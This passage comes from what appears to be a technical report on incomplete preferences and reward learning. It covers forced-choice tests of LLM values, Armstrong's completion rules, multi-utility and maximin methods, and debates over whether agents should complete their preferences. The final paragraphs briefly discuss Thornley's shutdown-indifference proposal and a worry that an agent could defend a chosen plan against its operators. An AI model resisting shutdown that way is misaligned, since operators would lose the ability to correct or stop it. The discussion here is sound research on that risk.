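Even the largest models sometimes chose "A" regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, and this improved the prediction of withheld choices for many models.

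The evidence fits indifference, but it also fits a pair that the model leaves unranked. A smaller change in the amount of money could distinguish the two. If $3,000 ties with the car and $3,100 is better than $3,000, then by transitivity $3,100 must be better than the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, the original answer could not have been a tie in a complete, transitive order that ranks more money above less. Treating an even split in the data as a tie would then misrepresent a pair that the model had left unranked.

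*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges a prominent result from Mazeika and colleagues, who inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries far above lives in others. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o again valued lives unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

Averaging over both orders doesn't settle this dispute. If GPT-4o were indifferent and always answered "A", the averages would be even, but the forced choices produced a hierarchy. That hierarchy might reflect a weak preference that the neutral option conceals, or one that the forced choice creates. The rating scales also differ from the original prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing tie. It does show that the ranking depends on the answer format, which none of the five robustness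 checks had varied in this way.

Presentation order can determine whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models chose between situations that violated different moral principles. In one set of situations, Llama 4's choices ranked seven principles consistently. When the two situations in each question were swapped, its choices contained a cycle.

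The most direct objection to fitting a single utility comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four lists of 50 items: jokes, people to sacrifice in a road accident, city populations, and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings.

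Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C each at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Choices based on a single set of scores, with the same random noise on every item, satisfy this condition. In nearly every case, the violations were too large to be explained by sampling error, and they remained significant for all models and lists when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice, often predicted withheld choices better than a single ranking.

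A single ranking can predict most pairs correctly even when these violations occur. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, so a ranking that predicts 94 percent of them correctly still gets about 70 wrong. Reversing even one pair of items that aren't next to each other in the ranking creates a cycle.

However, failing this test does not rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model allows more noise on some outcomes than on others. If A, B and C have means 1, 0.7 and 0 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the model predicts that A beats B 98 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent, and A beats C only 69 percent. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 98 percent of the time, even though the means give a consistent order. No choice of means and standard deviations can reproduce a majority cycle like the one found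 in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the separate rankings are distinct systems of value, learned from millions of writers and many annotators. Fitting Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking for the accident dilemmas and about three for jokes. But fitting OLMo 3 7B's choices took nearly five for city populations, where there is one correct order and no values to disagree about. Estimates near five are also the least reliable, since the method had trouble recovering five rankings from artificial data. Some of the extra rankings are probably patterns of error, and a good fit to the choices doesn't show which rankings reflect errors and which reflect values.

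## Settling on one completion or keeping many

When several complete orders fit the comparisons, the one that ordinary reward model training produces depends on the model's features, initial weights and penalties, and usually nobody has decided which it should be. A developer could instead choose one order by an explicit rule, or keep several and rely only on the rankings they share.

### Spacing the outcomes evenly

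Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed an explicit rule for turning a partial preference into a utility function, as part of a project on inferring people's values. He treated a partial preference, such as "the more people smile, the better", as a preorder on possible worlds.

The easy case is a preorder that splits into separate chains, with no rankings between them. Armstrong puts neighbours in a chain two units apart and centres each chain on zero, so an outcome that nobody compared with anything gets 0. In the six-outcome example, a and p get 2, b and q get 0, and c and r get −2. This gives a ∼ p ≻ b ∼ q ≻ c ∼ r, the only completion that stays the same when summaries and programs are swapped.

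In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell describe a preorder that doesn't split this way. They share a pizza, and both rank sausage first, cheese last, and pepperoni above mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and John ranks it below mushroom. Their shared preferences therefore leave anchovy unranked against pepperoni and mushroom.

For such cases, Armstrong has a general procedure:

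1. Treat outcomes that tie as one outcome.
2. Link two outcomes if one is strictly better and no third outcome lies between them. The pizzas have five links: sausage–pepperoni, pepperoni–mushroom, mushroom–cheese, sausage–anchovy and anchovy–cheese.
3. In each connected group, choose utilities that minimise the sum of squared differences across the links. A better outcome must not get a lower utility, the differences must add up to twice the number of links, and the utilities must add up to zero.

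Two paths lead from cheese to sausage, and the differences along both must total 10, so sausage is 5 units above cheese. The sum of the squared differences is smallest when each path divides those 5 units into equal steps. This gives sausage 2.5, pepperoni 0.83, anchovy 0, mushroom −0.83 and cheese −2.5. Anchovy is then between pepperoni and mushroom, although neither John nor David would put it there.

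Anchovy's position also depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose we add ham and onion, with sausage ≻ ham ≻ onion ≻ anchovy and no other new rankings except those that follow from these. Anchovy is now a quarter of the way from cheese to sausage and mushroom is a third, so mushroom ranks above anchovy, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

The procedure can even erase a strict preference, because it only forbids giving the better outcome a lower utility. Suppose that y ≻ x and that five separate chains x ≻ s₁ ≻ s₂ ≻ s₃ lead down from x. Each s₃ is also two links below y, through its own outcome t (y ≻ t ≻ s₃). Because x is three links above every s₃, evening out the links raises x to exactly the same utility as y. The resulting order is not a completion of the original, because it loses y ≻ x.

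One reader of Armstrong's proposal asked why a preorder should split into chains, since one with only w₁ ≺ w₃ and w₂ ≺ w₃ does not. Armstrong replied that sensible partial preferences do split, and that the general procedure handles the rest. A preference about a single feature, with everything else held fixed, produces chains. But the reader objected to calling only this case sensible, and the pizza preferences are ordinary too.

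The same reader asked what happens to the cycle w₁ ≺ w₂ ≺ w₃ ≺ w₁. Armstrong answered that a preorder can't contain it, because transitivity turns all three comparisons into ties, which the first step merges. He is right about preorders, but raw comparisons can contain such a cycle. Someone who takes their transitive closure and then merges the ties discards three strict preferences without noticing. The component test for finite data would detect the conflict before the merge.

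The most serious objection to centring each chain on zero is that it can give good and terrible worlds the same average utility. Suppose one partial preference ranks worlds where everyone has food, water and shelter, and another ranks worlds of extreme poverty. After centring, both sets of worlds have an average utility of zero. A penalty on large scores has the same effect on the separate components of a reward dataset.

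Armstrong later abandoned general preorders because they allow too many structures and need this complicated minimisation. His replacement, in *Toy model piece 4: partial preferences, re-re-visited*, uses a one-to-one map that takes a world to a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one fewer person. Following the map produces only chains and cycles. Worlds in a cycle get equal utility, and each chain spans one unit from bottom to top. The gap between an ice cream and a kick in the groin is therefore one unit, the same as the gap between the emptiest world and the fullest. Armstrong doesn't compare the chains with each other, and he reports that extending the scale to all worlds fails once several partial preferences are combined.

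A reader pointed out that the map also can't express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, because it can take apples to only one of them. Two separate maps could express it, but then someone has to combine them.

### Inferring values from other values

Even spacing uses no information about why anyone prefers anything. De Font-Reaulx thinks that the reasons are what make the value generalization problem solvable.

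He first considers statistical extrapolation, which lets Spotify predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of similar listeners. He doubts that this works for values in general, because many values depend on personal circumstances that have no close match in the population, and some outcomes, such as new kinds of catastrophe, have no precedent. The problem grows with an AI system's abilities, since a system that only picks songs needs accurate values only for songs, while a more capable one needs them for everything it could bring about.

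The point about precedents is too strong, because shared features can link an unprecedented outcome to familiar ones. De Font-Reaulx's worry is justified for outcomes that differ from familiar ones in ways that no two compared outcomes differed.

His alternative starts from the fact that people value many things as means to others. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. He gives the value of an outcome o as

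V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and the sum covers the outcomes that o might affect. A simple version of the impact, after rearranging, is

Impact(o, x) = (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)) × (V(x) − V(not x)),

with the probabilities taken from the person's own beliefs.

Suppose Miriam believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 to 4 percent, and she values avoiding flu at 50 units. The impact is 0.06 × 50 = 3 units. If the injection itself has a value of −1 unit to her, vaccination is worth 2, so it ranks above a cinema ticket worth 1, although she has never compared them. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and the ticket would rank higher.

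A utility function records that Miriam prefers vaccination but not why. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, might treat vaccination as rewarding to Miriam in itself. A system with that reward would keep vaccinating her after she became immune, and it would learn nothing about her dislike of flu.

The formula determines rankings that no chain of comparisons would, but only if the values of the more basic outcomes are on a common scale. Suppose a program is useful because it saves time and a summary because it informs. If the data don't compare time with information, the program and the summary remain unranked. The method also requires knowing the person's beliefs. If Miriam's employer requires the vaccination, her choice to get it is much weaker evidence that she minds having flu.

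### Ranking only where every reward agrees

The other approach is to keep more than one utility function. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, call a set U of functions a multi-utility representation of a preference if

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If the functions disagree about which of two outcomes is higher, the pair stays unranked. Every preorder on a finite set has such a representation, since it is the intersection of its completions. For the six-outcome example, the two rewards from the start of this report are enough:

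| | a | b | c | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards rank a above b, so a ≻ b. Reward 1 ranks a above p, but reward 2 ranks p above a, so a and p remain unranked relative to each other.

An option is maximal, or undominated, if no available option is strictly better. From the menu {a, b, q}, an agent may choose a or q but not b. The preference ranks neither a nor q above the other, so the agent may pick between them by habit, at random or by asking someone.

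Storing only the lowest and highest reward of each outcome can lose preferences that all the rewards share. With only these bounds, one outcome is certain to beat another only if its lowest reward exceeds the other's highest. In the table, a ranges from 2 to 5 and b from 1 to 4, so their intervals overlap even though a is higher than b under both rewards. All six intervals overlap, so the order of any pair can't be determined from them.

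Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed that a preference over lotteries can be represented by a set of expected utilities exactly when it is continuous and satisfies independence. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) lets the probabilities vary as well as the utilities. It shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty leaves a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world.

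Suppose a⁺ and p⁺ are slightly better versions of a and p, but a is still unranked against p⁺, and p against a⁺. One gamble gives a if a fair coin lands heads and p if it lands tails, and another gives p⁺ on heads and a⁺ on tails. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent must prefer the second gamble, because it gives a⁺ and p⁺ the same chances that the first gives a and p. This holds even though the agent has no preference between the two results however the coin lands. Ranking by agreement among expected utilities also favors the second gamble, because its average reward is higher under every reward function in the set.

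Small errors in the rewards can make a dominated option look undominated. In one of Gorno and Rivello's examples, outcomes are numbers from 0 to 1, and the true rewards are u(x) = x and v(x) = (x − 0.5)². Outcome 1 dominates 0, since v is 0.25 at both and u is higher at 1. If v is instead estimated as (x − 0.51)², its value is 0.2601 at 0 and 0.2401 at 1. Outcome 0 then has a higher estimated v than any other outcome, so it is undominated. The same thing happens whenever the estimated centre is above 0.5, however small the error.

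The larger drawback is that agreement often settles few comparisons. Under the earlier assumptions about HelpSteer3-Preference, ranking by agreement among all completions eliminates only the rejected responses and leaves all 40,476 preferred ones undominated. A developer who wanted to keep the best 30 percent of the pool would have no basis for choosing among the preferred responses.

### Choosing for the worst reward

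When the reward functions in a set disagree, maximin picks the option whose lowest reward across the set is highest. If the true reward function is in the set, the agent is sure to get at least that much, and no other option offers a better guarantee.

The bottom row of the table gives the lowest reward of each outcome. Maximin ties a with p, b with q and c with r, so it produces the same complete order as Armstrong's procedure. Taking the lowest reward always gives a complete order, because it assigns each outcome one number. An agent that uses maximin therefore has no gaps left in its preferences. Maximin can also lose strict preferences. If one option has rewards 1 and 5 and another has 1 and 2, maximin ties them, although the first is better.

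Maximin can favour randomising. A coin flip between a and p averages 3.5 under each reward, whereas either outcome alone has a worst case of 2.

The result also depends on the free constants. Adding 10 to every value of reward 1 changes none of its rankings, but it makes reward 2 the lower one for every outcome, so maximin chooses p. A developer can prevent this by fixing a reference outcome at zero in every reward, but then the choice of reference matters. If the reference is c, the lowest rewards of a and p are 2 and −1, so maximin chooses a. If the reference is r, they are −1 and 2, so maximin chooses p. In both cases, the agent picks the same type of outcome as the reference, whether a summary or a program.

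Choosing cautiously can greatly reduce expected reward. Suppose one option earns 1 under each of 100 reward functions, and another earns 10 under 99 of them and 0 under the last. Maximin chooses the first option because its worst case is better. If the reward functions are equally likely to be correct, that option earns 1 on average, while the second would earn 9.9.

A cautious agent also stays close to what it already knows. In the earlier example of a reward with Lipschitz constant 2, where u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the reward at 1.4 lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so an agent using maximin stays at 1. The same holds for any set of known rewards with a Lipschitz bound, because the worst case at a new point is below the best known reward. Without a bound, a new outcome could be arbitrarily bad, and the agent would reject everything new. This is a sensible way to avoid disasters that the comparisons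 don't cover, but the agent also misses any improvements outside them.

### Values without a common scale

Some gaps could exist only because nobody has asked the right question, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that others would remain after any number of questions. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

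If someone is deciding whether to move to a new country, slightly better pay there might not settle the matter, although it would if they valued the two options equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in practice, and they conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs these standards against each other where possible, and finally acts on the resulting order, which may be incomplete. They therefore consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-offs. Comparing two summaries of one article is probably such a task, but comparing a summary with a program may not be.

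Like de Font-Reaulx's account, this one holds that a learner needs the reasons behind preferences to predict new ones. But his formula adds every reason on one scale, so it always returns a single number. If some basic values have no common scale, the formula has to use a set of possible trade-offs instead. It then returns a set of values, which may leave two outcomes unranked.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are compact. A long list of comparisons takes up a lot of space and gives little guidance in a new situation. They recommend representations that are also compact but can leave some comparisons undecided, such as vectors of rewards, intervals of utility, and conditional preference networks.

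It is hard to tell a real gap in preferences from a missing or careless answer. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, gave annotators no way to report a tie or a gap. Choice data can sometimes provide indirect evidence of gaps. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) models each option with an upper and a lower utility. It shows how researchers can use an instrumental variable, an outside influence on choices that is unrelated to the preferences themselves, to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies its methods to votes in Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. For annotators, the order of the two responses might serve as such an influence, although order can also sway people who aren't paying attention.

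### Whether gaps cost an agent anything

Even if people have gaps in their preferences, an AI system that acts on those preferences might do better by filling them. This is the argument of *Why Not Subagents?*, and the shared pizza is its main example. The utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

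John and David receive random offers to exchange their current pizza and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can end up keeping mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni and could have reached it through those two exchanges.

They can avoid this by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with some probability, which a random draw settles at the signing. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If David's probability is 7/9, the chances of ending with each pizza, in percent, are:

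| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 0.8 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| With the contract | 0.8 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 16.8 | 48.8 |

The contract moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both people gain. If David also gives up his veto, their joint choices follow the complete order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

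Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever B is better than A and some C is unranked against both. If no three outcomes fit this pattern, treating every unranked pair as a tie gives a complete order, so the agent already behaves as if it had a utility function. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points: John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and they are assumed to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

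The philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on that second point in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He blames the loss on the veto rule, which considers one exchange at a time, and proposes the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It may choose freely among the rest. An agent that holds mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni will not keep the mushroom. It may still stop at anchovy, so its preferences remain incomplete.

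An agent that doesn't foresee the second trade will miss out on the pepperoni without knowing it, so Thornley sees no pressure on it to change. He grants that a designer who looks ahead might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, and that training might have the same effect. Even then, the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses a over p with probability k. Half the time, choosing p gives it access to a⁺, and the other half, choosing a gives it access to p⁺. The agent ends up with a dominated outcome with probability ½k + ½(1 − k) = ½, whatever k is, so committing it to a or to p doesn't help.

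Sami Petersen states and proves formal versions of this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. He shows that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The preferences need only be Suzumura consistent. If x ≻ y and y ∼ z, for instance, the rule eliminates y and then z, even if the agent has never ranked x against z.

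The pizza example supports Petersen. Before any offers arrive, an agent can compare whole plans by their expected utilities. The veto plan is worth 3.02 to each person, while a plan that always accepts both disputed exchanges is worth 3.06 to David and 3.10 to John. An agent that follows Petersen's rule would therefore never adopt the veto plan. It gets this improvement by planning ahead, without having to complete its preferences.

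The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent's preferences become complete in practice. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that the Caprice Rule fills the gaps over time, since each choice between unranked options restricts later choices. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never occur. Petersen proves a limit for agents that discover new options as they go. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, with every pair ranked within a class and none ranked between classes. Then, if no chance events intervene, the number of outcomes among which the choice stays arbitrary never falls below the number of classes. The six-outcome example has two classes, and the choice between a and p always stays arbitrary. The pizzas don't meet the condition, because sausage is ranked against both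 pepperoni and anchovy, which are unranked against each other.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Similarly, an agent that picks p from {a, a⁺, p} may pick a⁺ the next time. Calling a⁺ and p tied doesn't capture this, because p⁺ would then have to beat a⁺, whereas the agent might choose either.

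If an agent with several utilities can randomise between plans, every plan that no mixture dominates maximises some weighted average of those utilities. An observer who sees the agent carry out one such plan therefore can't tell it from an agent with a single reward. The difference shows only across repeated choices or in what else the agent would have accepted.

The purpose of the gap determines which of these matters. Thornley wants an agent that has no preference about when people shut it down, and so no reason to spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. The commenter argues that an agent doesn't serve this purpose if it picks a plan at random and then defends it against its operators, even if it would have been equally willing to pick another. Petersen agrees that leaving both options open at the start isn't enough and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to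 keep the agent from interfering.
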